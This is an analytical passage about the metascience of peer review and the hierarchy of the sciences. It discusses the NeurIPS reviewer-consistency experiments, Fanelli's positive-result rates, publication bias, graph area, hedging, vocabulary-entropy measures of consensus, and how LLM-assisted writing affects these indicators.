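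Most studies of journals compare reviewers within one review process. Finding out how much the outcome depends on the choice of reviewers requires repeating the whole process with different reviewers. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have done this twice. Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at such conferences, where reviewers read full papers and senior reviewers, called area chairs, recommend decisions.

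Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment as programme chairs in 2014 and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the chairs repeated this in 2021 with a much larger conference. The committees did not know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

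| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees reached different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Different decisions expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Accepted papers that the other committee did not accept | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Other reviewers would therefore have rejected about half the accepted papers. The 2021 figures slightly overstate the committees' agreement, because the 882 papers include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, and these count as agreement. Without them, the disagreement rate rises to 26.6% and kappa falls to 0.31.

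These kappas cannot be compared with the journal average of 0.17, because each NeurIPS decision combined three or four reviews and a discussion. Cortes and Lawrence estimated the reliability of individual reviewers with a model that splits each score into the paper's quality, the reviewer's general strictness, and an opinion of the paper that other reviewers do not share. They removed strictness and found that quality and unshared opinion had almost equal variances, 1.28 and 1.27, so they concluded that half of the variation in scores is subjective.

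An individual reliability of 0.5 is probably too optimistic. It would make averages over three reviewers correlate at about 0.75 between committees. The correlation was 0.55, which implies a reliability of about 0.29 for one reviewer. Committee members may have adjusted their scores after reading each other's, which would make the reviewers look more reliable than they were. The figure of 0.29 is within the range that Bornmann and colleagues found for journals and close to the NSF's figures for physics and economics.

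Beygelzimer and her colleagues also showed how strongly agreement depends on the share of papers a conference accepts. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers that a committee chose for oral or "spotlight" presentations, one committee would have accepted 29 and the other 25, with only three in common. That is 8% better than chance, whereas the same committees' ordinary decisions were 35% better than chance. Kappas from journals that reject 24% and 78% of papers may therefore differ even if the referees are equally consistent.

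Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment at a machine learning conference since. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) calls the two NeurIPS experiments the only direct measurements, and estimates disagreement from the public scores of 36,113 papers submitted to another conference, ICLR, between 2017 and 2025. Huang fits a statistical model to each year's scores and simulates two committees for every paper. The simulated committees disagree on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend over the period, although submissions grew 24-fold. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the method, assuming four reviewers per paper, predicted 21.9% disagreement for the 2021 experiment, where the measured rate was 26.6%.

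### Why do reviewers disagree?

Low agreement between reviewers could mean that a field lacks consensus, but reviewers would also disagree more if they were overloaded or if an editor had chosen them for their different expertise.

Conference organisers worry most about overload. Su and Su, in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, warn that submissions to AI conferences are growing much faster than the supply of good reviewers, and that noisy scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers in the hope of getting lucky. Submissions to NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between the experiments without any visible increase in disagreement, but the number of reviewers also grew, from about 1,500 to more than 8,000, so each still had about four papers. The experiments show that a conference can grow without becoming less consistent if its reviewers' workloads stay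 about the same, but not what happens when workloads rise.

Reviewers sometimes disagree because an editor deliberately chose them for their different expertise. A paper on malaria, for example, might go to a statistician and a parasitologist, who will judge different parts of it. Bornmann and his co-authors quote Bailar, who thought that too much agreement means an editor has chosen redundant reviewers, and Langfeldt, who argued that a panel with low agreement may be highly competent because it represents many views of what is valuable. In grant review, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues examined reviewers' similarity, expertise and research area, among other factors, and found that most had only small effects (*Why do reviewers disagree?*, 2026).

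The most useful evidence comes from what reviewers wrote. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, used a language model to split the public reviews of 298 papers from the 2021 experiment into separate claims. Even with loose matching, the other committee had raised only 34% of these claims, and 81% of issues were raised by only one reviewer. Reviewers were therefore mostly noticing different things rather than contradicting each other. Committees also overlapped more on evaluations, such as whether a technique was original, than on concrete points about a paper's contents (40% against 31%). If clashing standards were the main problem, one would expect the reverse, although general judgements are also easier to match.

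Some of the criticisms were wrong. The language model classified about 18% of the reviewers' concrete claims as contradicted by the paper. However, it checked the claims against final versions, and authors may have added missing material after the reviews.

After telling authors the 2021 results, the organisers asked senior reviewers why two committees had reached different decisions on the same paper, and the answers suggest a mixture of causes. In 48% of responses, the reviewers said the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they preferred the other's. Some of the real disagreements were about how valuable a contribution was, which indicates a lack of consensus. In others, one committee had found a flaw, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. If the second committee would have agreed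 that it was a flaw once shown it, the researchers share the same standards and one group read more carefully.

Agreement between reviewers measures a field's consensus only loosely, and it can be low even when the field widely accepts its theories and methods. High agreement can be misleading too. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would be perfectly consistent if both accepted the papers with the most references. At the 2014 NeurIPS conference, the scores of accepted papers did not correlate significantly with their later citations. *APRES* (2026) found that committees of language models can agree with each other significantly more often than the human NeurIPS committees did. If a conference replaced its reviewers with such models, its kappa would rise even if its researchers agreed no more than before.

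## Do softer sciences report more positive results?

Reviewers' verdicts, citations and survey answers all show what researchers think of each other's work, whereas Fanelli tried to measure hardness from their results. He counted how often researchers who tested a hypothesis concluded that it was right, which he called a positive result, and predicted that softer sciences would report positive results more often.

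The prediction rests on confirmation bias, the tendency to find what one expects. Every scientist has it, but theory and method limit how far it can influence results. A geologist who tests whether a rock contains a certain compound gets a yes or a no. A psychologist who tests whether a course improves children's concentration can measure concentration with a computer task, a teacher's rating or a parent's questionnaire. She can also leave out children who missed lessons, or analyse boys and girls separately. If the course does nothing and she tries five independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If she sincerely believes in the course, she may decide that the measure that showed an effect was the right one all along.

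### Counting confirmed hypotheses

Fanelli searched 10,837 journals for papers containing the phrase "test the hypothesis" or a variant of it. The database assigns each journal to one of 22 disciplines, and he randomly drew up to 150 papers from most of them. He excluded multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and found no usable papers in mathematics, which left 20 disciplines. A later summary, *A proxy for studying positive-outcome bias without meta-analysis* (Fanelli, 2011), gives the period as 2000 to 2007 and adds that he dropped about 12% of the papers he found because they did not test a hypothesis.

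He then read each abstract, and the full text if necessary, and scored the paper as positive if its authors had concluded that the hypothesis was fully or partially supported, and negative otherwise. If a paper tested several hypotheses, he used only the first. An assistant with brief written instructions scored 18 of 20 papers the same way.

Of the 2,434 papers in the final sample, 2,045 (84%) reported a positive result. Space science had the lowest share, 70.2%, and psychology and psychiatry the highest, 91.5%.

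Fanelli compared fields by their odds, meaning the number of positive papers for every negative one. In space science, 70.2% of papers were positive, which gives odds of about 2.4 (70.2 / 29.8). In psychology and psychiatry, 91.5% were positive, which gives odds of about 10.8 (91.5 / 8.5). The odds ratio, calculated before rounding, is about 4.6. This makes the difference look larger than the percentages do, because psychologists reported positive results only 1.3 times as often as space scientists, although space scientists reported negative results 3.5 times as often as psychologists.

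Fanelli's headline figure is slightly higher, at around 5, because he adjusted for papers that test several hypotheses. In these papers the first hypothesis is often rejected in favour of a later one, so counting only the first makes the papers look more negative than they are. They made up 18% of the social science sample and less than 2% of the physical science sample. Fanelli made the adjustment with logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a positive result while holding the others constant. This raised the odds ratio for psychology and psychiatry to 4.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 10.2. The ratio for economics and business was similar, at 5.1.

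He also grouped the disciplines into three domains and adjusted for whether they were pure or applied. The odds of a positive result were 2.3 times as high in the social sciences as in the physical sciences, and 1.3 times as high in the biological sciences. The hierarchy predicts this order, although the biological sciences were closer to the physical sciences than to the social sciences.

### Physics next to social science

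Individual disciplines follow the order much less closely. The table gives some of Fanelli's adjusted odds ratios, with space science as the baseline, and the share of positive results that each implies for papers with a single hypothesis.

| Discipline | Odds ratio | Implied share positive |
|---|---|---|
| Space science | 1 | 70% |
| Geosciences | 1.22 | 74% |
| Environment and ecology | 1.42 | 77% |
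| Plant and animal sciences | 1.60 | 79% |
| Physics | 2.35 | 85% |
| Chemistry | 2.49 | 85% |
| Social sciences, general | 2.74 | 87% |
| Molecular biology and genetics | 2.95 | 87% |
| Biology and biochemistry | 3.37 | 89% |
| Materials science | 4.03 | 90% |
| Psychology and psychiatry | 4.94 | 92% |

Physics and general social science are only two percentage points apart, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The ratio of 5 is so high partly because the baseline, space science, has an unusually low rate. With physics as the baseline, the ratio for psychology would be 2.1. Comparing the highest and lowest of 20 disciplines also exaggerates the gap. Even if every discipline had a true rate of 84%, the highest and lowest would differ by about 12 points by chance in samples of about 120 papers each. The observed gap was 21 points, so chance could explain a good part of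 it, but not all.

Within biology, ecology and the study of whole plants and animals are supposedly softer than molecular biology and biochemistry, yet they report fewer positive results. Fanelli found a similar reversal when sorting papers by method. Studies of animal behaviour reported fewer positive results than studies of the physical and chemical properties of living things, although behaviour is usually considered more complex. The odds of a positive result were twice as high in studies of human behaviour as in studies of animal behaviour. Fanelli suggests that people can sense what an experimenter expects and act accordingly. If so, part of the excess of positive results in psychology comes from the participants, regardless of the state of its theories.

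The hierarchy disappeared in applied disciplines. The odds of a positive result in the applied social sciences were only 1.1 times those in the applied physical sciences, and positive results were common in all applied fields. With 743 applied papers, Fanelli would very probably have detected an odds ratio of 2.5 but could easily have missed one of 1.5. He suggests that applied researchers more often test whether two things are related than why, and that hypotheses about whether they are related are more likely to be true. Rewards for success may matter too. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 93% of 82 papers applying machine learning to fluid equations claimed to beat standard methods, mostly by comparison with weak ones.

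Fanelli's models never explained more than about 5% of the variation in whether papers were positive. Most papers were positive in each of the 20 disciplines, so knowing a paper's discipline would never change the best guess about its result. Fanelli points out that ecological studies typically explain about as little and that narrower categories might explain more, but a factor this weak is a poor guide to any single field.

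The search phrase may also favour some fields. Among papers from the 1990s, Fanelli found it in 14,181 abstracts in clinical medicine but only 92 in physics, 79 in space science and 26 in materials science. Physicists seldom describe their work this way, and those who do may not be typical. Fanelli concedes that physicists and astronomers might use the phrase more when a hypothesis fails, and sociologists when it succeeds. He thinks this would show that physical scientists try harder to refute their ideas. That is possible, but a physicist who measures a constant more precisely has no hypothesis to refute. Leaving out such papers changes the score for physics for reasons unrelated to its rigour.

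Fanelli knew each paper's discipline when he scored it, and he had already predicted which disciplines would report more positive results. He acknowledges that he could not rule out confirmation bias.

### A gap that opened in the 1990s

*Negative results are disappearing from most disciplines and countries* (Fanelli, 2012) extended the sample back to 1990. Among more than 4,600 papers, the share with positive results rose from about 70% in 1990 to 86% in 2007, and it rose faster in the social sciences and some biomedical fields. Fanelli proposed that research was becoming less pioneering, less objective, or both. If a high share of positive results marks a soft science, almost all of science was becoming softer, as the fall in Price's index would also imply.

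The title is easy to misread. Fanelli later clarified that negative results fell as a share of hypothesis-testing papers, but not in number.

De Winter and Dodou (2015), in *A surge of p-values between 0.041 and 0.049 in recent decades*, reanalysed the data in Fanelli's graphs and found that the share of positive results had increased by 1.44 percentage points a year in the social sciences, 0.92 in the biological sciences and 0.65 in the physical sciences. They objected that the confidence intervals overlap. This is a fair criticism of the comparisons with biology, but the intervals for the social and physical sciences barely overlap, and those two slopes differ by 0.79 points a year, give or take about 0.65. So the share probably did rise faster in the social sciences than in the physical sciences.

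The other comparison is stronger evidence against the hierarchy. Averaged over 1991 to 2007, the share of positive results was 78.3% in the physical sciences, 80.1% in the biological and 81.5% in the social. The hierarchy predicts this order, but the 3.2-point gap between the physical and social sciences is only a little larger than sampling error. Combining these averages with the slopes suggests that the social sciences were about 3 points below the physical sciences in 1991 and 9 or 10 points above them in 2007. The 1991 figure is too uncertain to show a reversal, but it gives no sign of a hierarchy at the start of the period. The subject matter of the social sciences did not become more complex relative to that of the physical sciences in those 16 years, so complexity alone can't explain a gap that opened so quickly.

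De Winter and Dodou also noted that Fanelli had scored the papers from 2000 to 2007 before those from the 1990s. If his standards changed between the two batches, some of the apparent rise over time would be an artefact of his scoring.

They then collected their own data by searching 30.7 million abstracts from 1990 to 2013 for signs of statistical significance. Many researchers report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as theirs if there were no real effect, and by convention call the result significant if the p-value is below 0.05. De Winter and Dodou compared how often abstracts contained p-values just below 0.05 and just above it, the phrases "significant difference" and "no significant difference", and the expressions p < 0.05 and p > 0.05.

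De Winter and Dodou's results depended on their search terms. Just-significant p-values outnumbered just-non-significant ones by 1.6 to 1 in 1990 and by 4.7 to 1 in 2013, which looks like a growing preference for positive results. But the ratio of p < 0.05 to p > 0.05 fell from 19.7 to 5.6 over the same years. The ranking of fields also varied. The physical sciences had the highest ratio of "significant difference" to "no significant difference", while the social sciences had the highest ratio of p < 0.05 to p > 0.05. De Winter and Dodou concluded that they had found no support for the hierarchy of the sciences.

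This is limited evidence against the hierarchy, because a computer search can't tell which result answered a paper's main question. Physical scientists also seldom use p-values, and 84% of their papers with just-significant p-values were also classified as biological, so the search mostly missed ordinary physics. But if changing the search term can reverse the ranking, Fanelli's ranking may also depend on the single phrase he chose.

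### Could the hypotheses simply be right?

A high share of positive results doesn't have to mean bias. Researchers might be testing safer hypotheses, which are more likely to be true, or running studies with more statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect that exists. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016) names both as possible contributors to the rise over time. If researchers report every test honestly, then:

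share positive = (share of hypotheses that are true × power) + (share that are false × false-positive rate)

If studies have 80% power, a common target, only 80% of tests would be expected to give positive results even if every hypothesis were true. With the usual 5% false-positive rate, reaching psychology's 91.5% without bias would take something like 95% power and hypotheses that are true 96% of the time.

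Power cannot explain Fanelli's hierarchy, because it works in the opposite direction. He notes that power is typically low in the social and behavioural sciences and much of biology, and high in physics and chemistry, where measurements contain little noise. If only power mattered, physicists would report at least as many positive results as sociologists. Two fields can also have similar rates of positive results for very different reasons. If physicists have 99% power, test hypotheses that are true 85% of the time and publish everything, 85% of their papers will be positive. If sociologists have 25% power and test hypotheses that are true 75% of the time, only 20 of every 100 tests will be positive. But if they publish all 20 positive results and only 3 of the 80 negative ones, 87% of their papers will be positive. These are the table's rates for physics and general social science.

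It is harder to rule out that softer fields test safer hypotheses. Fanelli suggests that researchers in these fields may rely more on informal observation before the formal test, so the test mostly confirms what they have already seen. He also suggests that young fields tend to test whether two things are related, while mature fields test proposed hidden mechanisms, which are less likely to be correct. In that case, the share of positive results would partly reflect a field's age.

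Publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones, is the best documented of the less innocent causes. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* describes 62 registered clinical trials, 38 with positive results and 24 with negative. Researchers published 37 of the positive trials and eight of the negative ones, but presented five of those eight as positive. As a result, 42 of the 45 published trials (93%) appeared positive, although only 61% of the registered trials were.

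### Registered reports

Psychologists have created something close to an experiment on this question with registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and commits to publishing the paper before anyone knows the results. Authors then have no reason to hide a failure or search the data for a success.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with 152 standard psychology papers, which they found using Fanelli's search phrase (*Positive result rates in psychology*). The first hypothesis in each paper had a positive result in 96% of the standard papers and 44% of the registered reports.

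The odds ratio for positive results between standard and registered reports in psychology is about 30, far larger than the ratio of 5 between psychology and space science. The share of positive results in registered reports is also well below the 70% that Fanelli found in space science. Human behaviour is equally complex in both formats, so the share of positive results depends heavily on how a field publishes.

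The comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to bias, because researchers choose which format to use. Someone who doubts a famous finding may prefer to test it in a registered report, while someone confident of success may not bother with one. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two standard papers and again found fewer supported hypotheses in the registered reports, but thought further research was needed to establish the cause. In a sample of 12 papers of each kind, she found some signs that researchers had written their hypotheses after seeing the results in the standard papers, but none in the registered reports.

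Other comparisons found smaller gaps. *Preregistration in practice* describes two that also included ordinary preregistered studies, in which researchers record a plan in advance without any promise of publication. In one, the share of positive results was 64% in preregistered publications and 79% in others. In the other, the shares were 48% and 66%. The odds ratio is about 2 in both. The figures for standard psychology papers in the three comparisons, 96%, 79% and 66%, also differ by more than psychology and space science did in Fanelli's study. Different ways of choosing and scoring papers can therefore move a single field from one end of his ranking to the other.

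### How strong is the filter?

Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026), in *It must be very hard to publish null results*, estimated publication bias across political science. They used a language model to extract information from 101,475 articles published since 2010, after checking that it did so more reliably than trained graduate students. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistical tests, 94% reported at least one significant result in the abstract and only about 2% reported nothing but null results (tests that detected no effect). The 94% is not comparable with Fanelli's 84%, because it counts articles with any significant result, whereas Fanelli counted papers that supported their first hypothesis.

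To estimate how many null results to expect, Briggs and colleagues assumed that three quarters of political scientists' hypotheses are true and used an earlier estimate that the average test has 25% power. By the formula above, 80% of tests should then give null results. A study with five independent tests would get only null results about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Just 2% of abstracts report only null results, so they calculate that a study with no significant result has less than a 4% chance of producing a published abstract that mentions any of its results.

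The assumptions would have to be very wrong to remove the filter. Even if power were 50%, which Briggs and colleagues consider implausibly high, and half of all hypotheses were true, about 70% of tests should give null results. Across reasonable assumptions, the team estimates that significant results are 10 to 100 times as likely as null results to be published. So neither safe hypotheses nor high power can explain the shortage of null results in political science.

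The filter against null results hardly varied within the discipline or over time. Null-only abstracts made up 1.8% of the total in 2010–2014 and 1.7% in 2020–2024, although many more authors were sharing data and preregistering studies by then. The share was 3.1% for experiments and 6.3% for preregistered studies, but authors who preregister may already be more willing than others to report null results.

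Briggs and colleagues could not tell whether authors or journals do most of the filtering, but they cite two studies that point to authors. In a programme of survey experiments, researchers were less likely to write up null results than other results. At an economics journal, the suspicious clustering of results around the significance threshold was already present in submitted manuscripts, and peer review changed it little.

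A strong filter in political science supports Fanelli's reasoning about soft fields, but it doesn't show that physicists filter less. To test that, researchers would also have to estimate power and the share of true hypotheses in physics, then compare the expected number of null results with the published number. This would test the hierarchy better than the raw share of positive results does, because it would distinguish fields where null results go unpublished from fields where they are rare.

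## Can graphs and wording show how hard a field is?

The share of positive results depends on which hypotheses researchers test and which results they publish. Authors also make smaller choices, such as whether to draw a graph, how much background to repeat and whether to write "shows" or "suggests". Several indicators of hardness are based on these choices, which an analyst can count without judging whether a paper's conclusions are right.

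### The space that graphs take up

Fractional graph area is the share of page area that graphs occupy. The statistician William Cleveland introduced it in 1984 in *Graphs in Scientific Publications*. If an eight-page paper has 400 square centimetres of printed space per page and its graphs cover 320 square centimetres in total, its fractional graph area is 320 / 3,200, or 10%. A field's score is the average for a sample of papers from its journals.

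*Scientific graphs and the hierarchy of the sciences* (Smith, Best and colleagues, 2000) compared the graph area of seven disciplines, from physics to sociology, with academics' ratings of how hard each one is. The correlation was 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Across ten subfields of psychology it was 0.93. The psychology result is more surprising because psychologists in different subfields mostly follow the same style manual, so journals' rules are less likely to explain it.

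Smith and his co-authors took their explanation from Bruno Latour, a French sociologist who studied how scientists turn laboratory events into marks on paper. According to Evans and colleagues, Smith's group argued that graphs express agreed knowledge compactly. A graph of a glacier's thickness against time persuades Ben only if he already accepts Ana's radar, her way of averaging and her choice of what to plot. If he doubted any of these, she would need paragraphs of argument instead. An older indicator, the length of doctoral dissertations and their abstracts, relies on the same reasoning. Evans and colleagues report that ordering disciplines by length closely matched the conventional hierarchy.

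However, scientists may share less understanding of graphs than this account requires. *Emergence of Graphing Practices in Scientific Research* (2004) describes studies in which scientists interpreted graphs from undergraduate courses in their own disciplines and often gave readings that an instructor would have marked wrong. Those graphs belong to the core, where agreement should be strongest. Graphs may therefore be a shorthand among people who work on the same problem, but not across a whole discipline.

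Graph area may also depend on the kind of data a field collects. A physicist who measures a current at fifty voltages has a curve to draw, while a sociologist who compares four social classes may need only a few numbers. Cleveland's survey of 57 journals found that mathematicians, like social scientists, used far fewer graphs than natural scientists, although few people consider mathematics a soft field.

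A lack of numbers does not seem to explain why softer fields use fewer graphs. In 2002, Smith and other colleagues found that the softer subfields of psychology used more tables and statistical tests than the harder ones. This matters for Latour's argument because tables are compact too. If compactness were all that counted, tables and graphs should both become more common as fields get harder. Arsenault, Smith and Beauchamp (2006), in *Visual Inscriptions in the Scientific Hierarchy*, surveyed journals in seven disciplines to check whether the link with hardness extends from graphs to other visual displays.

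### What a correlation over seven points can show

The correlation of 0.97 between graph area and rated hardness is based on only seven disciplines, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to almost 1. For the ten subfields of psychology, the interval runs from 0.72 to 0.98. Graph area and rated hardness are therefore almost certainly related, though perhaps less closely than the reported correlations suggest.

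The correlation is much less useful for choosing between a graded hierarchy and a single divide. Suppose raters give seven disciplines hardness scores of 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and graphs fill 15% of the page in each of the top three and 3% in each of the other four. Graph area then changes in a single step, yet its correlation with hardness is 0.87. If the raters also leave a gap between the groups, scoring them 9, 8, 7 and 4, 3, 2, 1, the correlation rises to 0.94. Testing the hierarchy would require looking at the order within each group, where there are only three or four points.

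Academics' ratings also mostly reflect reputation, and graph area has become harder to measure. Evans and colleagues point out that online articles often link to figures instead of printing them on a page, and that online journals have fewer limits on space. Anyone repeating Cleveland's survey today would have to decide how to measure figures that readers can enlarge.

### Counting hedges

Authors also show how sure they are through the verbs and adverbs they choose. Linguists call words such as "may", "suggests" and "possibly" hedges, and words such as "proves" and "clearly" boosters. If data settle more questions in hard fields, authors in those fields should need fewer hedges.

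Ken Hyland's *Stance and engagement* (2005) counted hedges and boosters in 240 research articles, 30 from each of eight disciplines. Physicists used 9.6 hedges per 1,000 words, biologists 13.6, sociologists 14.7 and philosophers 18.5. Mechanical engineers used the fewest, 8.2, and marketing researchers the most, 20.0. This is roughly the traditional order, although biologists were much closer to sociologists than to physicists. Boosters did not follow this order. Physicists used 6.0 per 1,000 words, sociologists 5.1 and philosophers 9.7, so philosophers used more hedges and more boosters than either physicists or sociologists.

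It is unclear what hedging shows about a field, because careful authors hedge more than careless ones. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) reports that Hyland described hedging in 1996 as a way to be precise and cautious while anticipating objections. After one small trial, "the drug may reduce pain" is an accurate statement of the evidence. Writing "the drug reduces pain" instead would overstate the evidence but make the field look harder.

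Political scientists' tests have low power, by the estimate that Briggs and colleagues used, so many of their findings should be heavily hedged. If they stopped hedging, their score for hardness would improve, but their papers would become less trustworthy. An analyst could separate honesty from uncertainty by comparing how often authors hedge with how often other researchers replicate their claims. In a well-calibrated field, hedged claims would fail to replicate more often than those stated flatly.

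Hedging also varies with language. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reviews small studies in which native English speakers hedged more than native Vietnamese speakers, and authors writing in German hedged more than those writing in Chinese. A field could therefore score as harder because more of its authors come from places where people write more directly. The review also cites a comparison of 150 basic and clinical articles in an Iranian medical journal. The clinical articles had more hedges, as expected of the softer subject, but the difference was not statistically significant.

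Counting words is a crude way to find hedges. "May" can express permission, and in "earlier authors suggested that the ice was stable, but it is not", the word "suggested" does not weaken the author's own claim. Computational linguists have built collections of text in which each hedge is linked to the statement it applies to, but most comparisons of disciplines only count the words.

### Entropy as a measure of consensus

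Evans and colleagues analyzed the whole vocabulary of a discipline instead of a list of special words. They expected researchers who agree on theories, methods and problems to keep using the same terms for them, and competing schools to each use their own. Agreement should therefore concentrate a discipline's language in fewer words.

The sample was a random 5% of the articles from 1991 to 2011 that the Web of Science assigns to eight disciplines: physics, chemistry, mathematics, biology, economics, psychology, sociology and political science. It contained 167,959 documents, each made up of a title and abstract, and was divided into seven three-year periods.

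Their measure uses Shannon entropy, which is high when a text spreads its words evenly over the vocabulary and low when a few words dominate. If *p* is the share of the text that a given word makes up, the entropy is the sum of −*p* log *p* over all the words. The highest possible value, which occurs when every word is equally common, is the logarithm of the number of different words. Then:

consensus = 1 − (entropy / maximum entropy)

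Suppose a body of text on glaciers has 16 words drawn from a vocabulary of four. "Ice" appears eight times, "melt" four times, and "flow" and "debris" twice each, giving shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75. The maximum for four words is 2, so consensus is 1 − 1.75/2 = 0.125. If each word appeared four times, consensus would be 0. If "ice" appeared 13 times and the others once each, it would be 0.50. The eight disciplines' actual scores lie roughly between 0.12 and 0.21.

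Evans and colleagues also used two measures to compare each three-year period with the one before. The first, rapid discovery, measures how much of the vocabulary changes. If two periods each have 100 different words and share 55 of them, the similarity is 55 / (√100 × √100) = 0.55 and the rapid discovery score is 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. They expected high scores in hard fields, where researchers try many new ideas and soon drop most of them. The second, stability, weights each word by how often authors use it, so it mainly reflects whether a field's most common terms stay the same. They expected this to be high in hard fields too, because those fields have a settled core.

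The natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences on consensus, stability and rapid discovery. The consensus scores ranked the disciplines in close to the traditional order, and so did the stability scores, except that economics came ahead of biology. The rapid discovery scores matched that order less well, because chemists and biologists replaced their vocabulary faster than physicists did, and sociologists and political scientists replaced theirs faster than economists and psychologists did.

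Chemistry may lead because chemists name every new compound, and each name counts as a new word whether or not anyone uses it again. Sampling also inflates the score in every discipline. Because the sample includes only one article in twenty, a rare word can seem to vanish from a field when it is still in use but does not appear in the next sample.

To check whether the three measures reflect one underlying quality, the team calculated Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 when measures are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly. It was 0.73, just above the 0.7 that researchers commonly treat as the minimum. This supports combining the measures, but the quality they share could be consensus or something else that varies between the eight disciplines.

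### The size of the samples

One possible measure of a field's hardness is the amount of text. Over the seven periods, the physics sample contains about 5.1 million words, chemistry 4.1 million, biology 1.1 million, mathematics 0.73 million, economics 0.68 million, psychology 0.51 million, sociology 0.26 million and political science 0.24 million. This is the traditional order of the sciences, except that biology and mathematics are swapped.

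Sample size affects the consensus score because a longer text contains more rare words. These raise the maximum entropy, which depends on the number of different words, much more than the actual entropy, since each one makes up so little of the text. Suppose authors in a field draw 90% of their words evenly from 1,000 common ones and the other 10% evenly from rare ones. A small sample with 4,000 rare words has a consensus score of 0.13, while a larger sample from the same field, with 26,000 rare words, scores 0.26. The total vocabularies, 5,000 and 27,000 words, are about the size of those in a typical sociology sample and the largest physics sample in the study. In this simplified model, sample size alone produces a bigger gap than the one between the highest- and lowest-scoring disciplines.

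Evans and colleagues found similar results with broader samples of each discipline, and with phrases of up to five words instead of single words. These checks don't remove the problem if the natural science samples stayed larger. Drawing the same number of words from every discipline would be a better check.

The mathematics and economics samples were similar in size in every period, with 185,262 and 185,383 words in the last one, but mathematics still scored higher on consensus. So the language of mathematics is probably more concentrated than that of economics. But this might be for reasons other than agreement, such as the stock phrases mathematicians use to state theorems.

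Researchers can also use the same word to mean different things. Evans and colleagues give the example of "culture", which means one thing to anthropologists and another to biologists. They argue that such differences mostly show up in the surrounding words, and their results with two-word phrases correlated at 0.94 or higher with those for single words. This check works well for words whose meanings differ between disciplines, but less well for rival schools within one discipline, such as sociologists who write "social class" equally often but define it differently.

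### Prose written with language models

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many researchers have used large language models to draft or polish their papers, so any measure based on wording now partly reflects how these models write.

The broadest estimate comes from Siler (2026), *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Siler analysed the full text of 7.3 million articles published by Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS between 2020 and 2025. He compiled 228 words whose use rose sharply after 2022 and scored each article by how often it used them. By this method, 12% of articles published in 2023 and 57% of those published in 2025 showed signs of a language model's influence.

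The true share is probably higher. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, argue that Siler's method assumes that people and models use the marker words at entirely different rates, when the rates overlap. They extended the trend from 2018 to 2022 to estimate how many papers would have contained such words without language models. On that trend, "these" would have appeared in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. The extra 17 percentage points are 25% of the 67% of abstracts expected to lack the word, so authors must have used models for at least 25% of abstracts. Using many marker words together, the researchers estimated that 77% of biomedical papers in 2025, and 89% in that December, contained some model-assisted text. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into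 LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, had estimated a minimum of 13.5% for 2024 abstracts.

All such estimates depend on a guess about how people would have written without the models. In the blog post *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, telescoper (2026), the editor of an astrophysics journal, quotes a study of astronomy papers, according to which the frequency these words would otherwise have had "stopped being observable in November 2022".

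Language models could make a field look more united than it is. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, found that model-modified text in natural language processing papers has a less varied vocabulary. In health informatics, according to *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), model-assisted papers covered a narrower spread of topics and meanings. On Evans and colleagues' measure, a narrower vocabulary generally produces a higher consensus score. Models may also increase the amount of text, since *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2025) links their adoption to a large rise in researchers' output, and bigger samples would raise the score further.

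Hedging has also declined in some fields. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedges in machine learning abstracts fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed level. In Hyland's counts, physicists used about 35% fewer hedges than sociologists, so the drop in machine learning over a few years was almost two-thirds as large as the gap between those two fields, although the word lists and types of text differ. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) also found a decline from about 2024, mostly in abstracts that showed signs of a language model's influence. Those abstracts also used more first-person pronouns, which some composite indices include.

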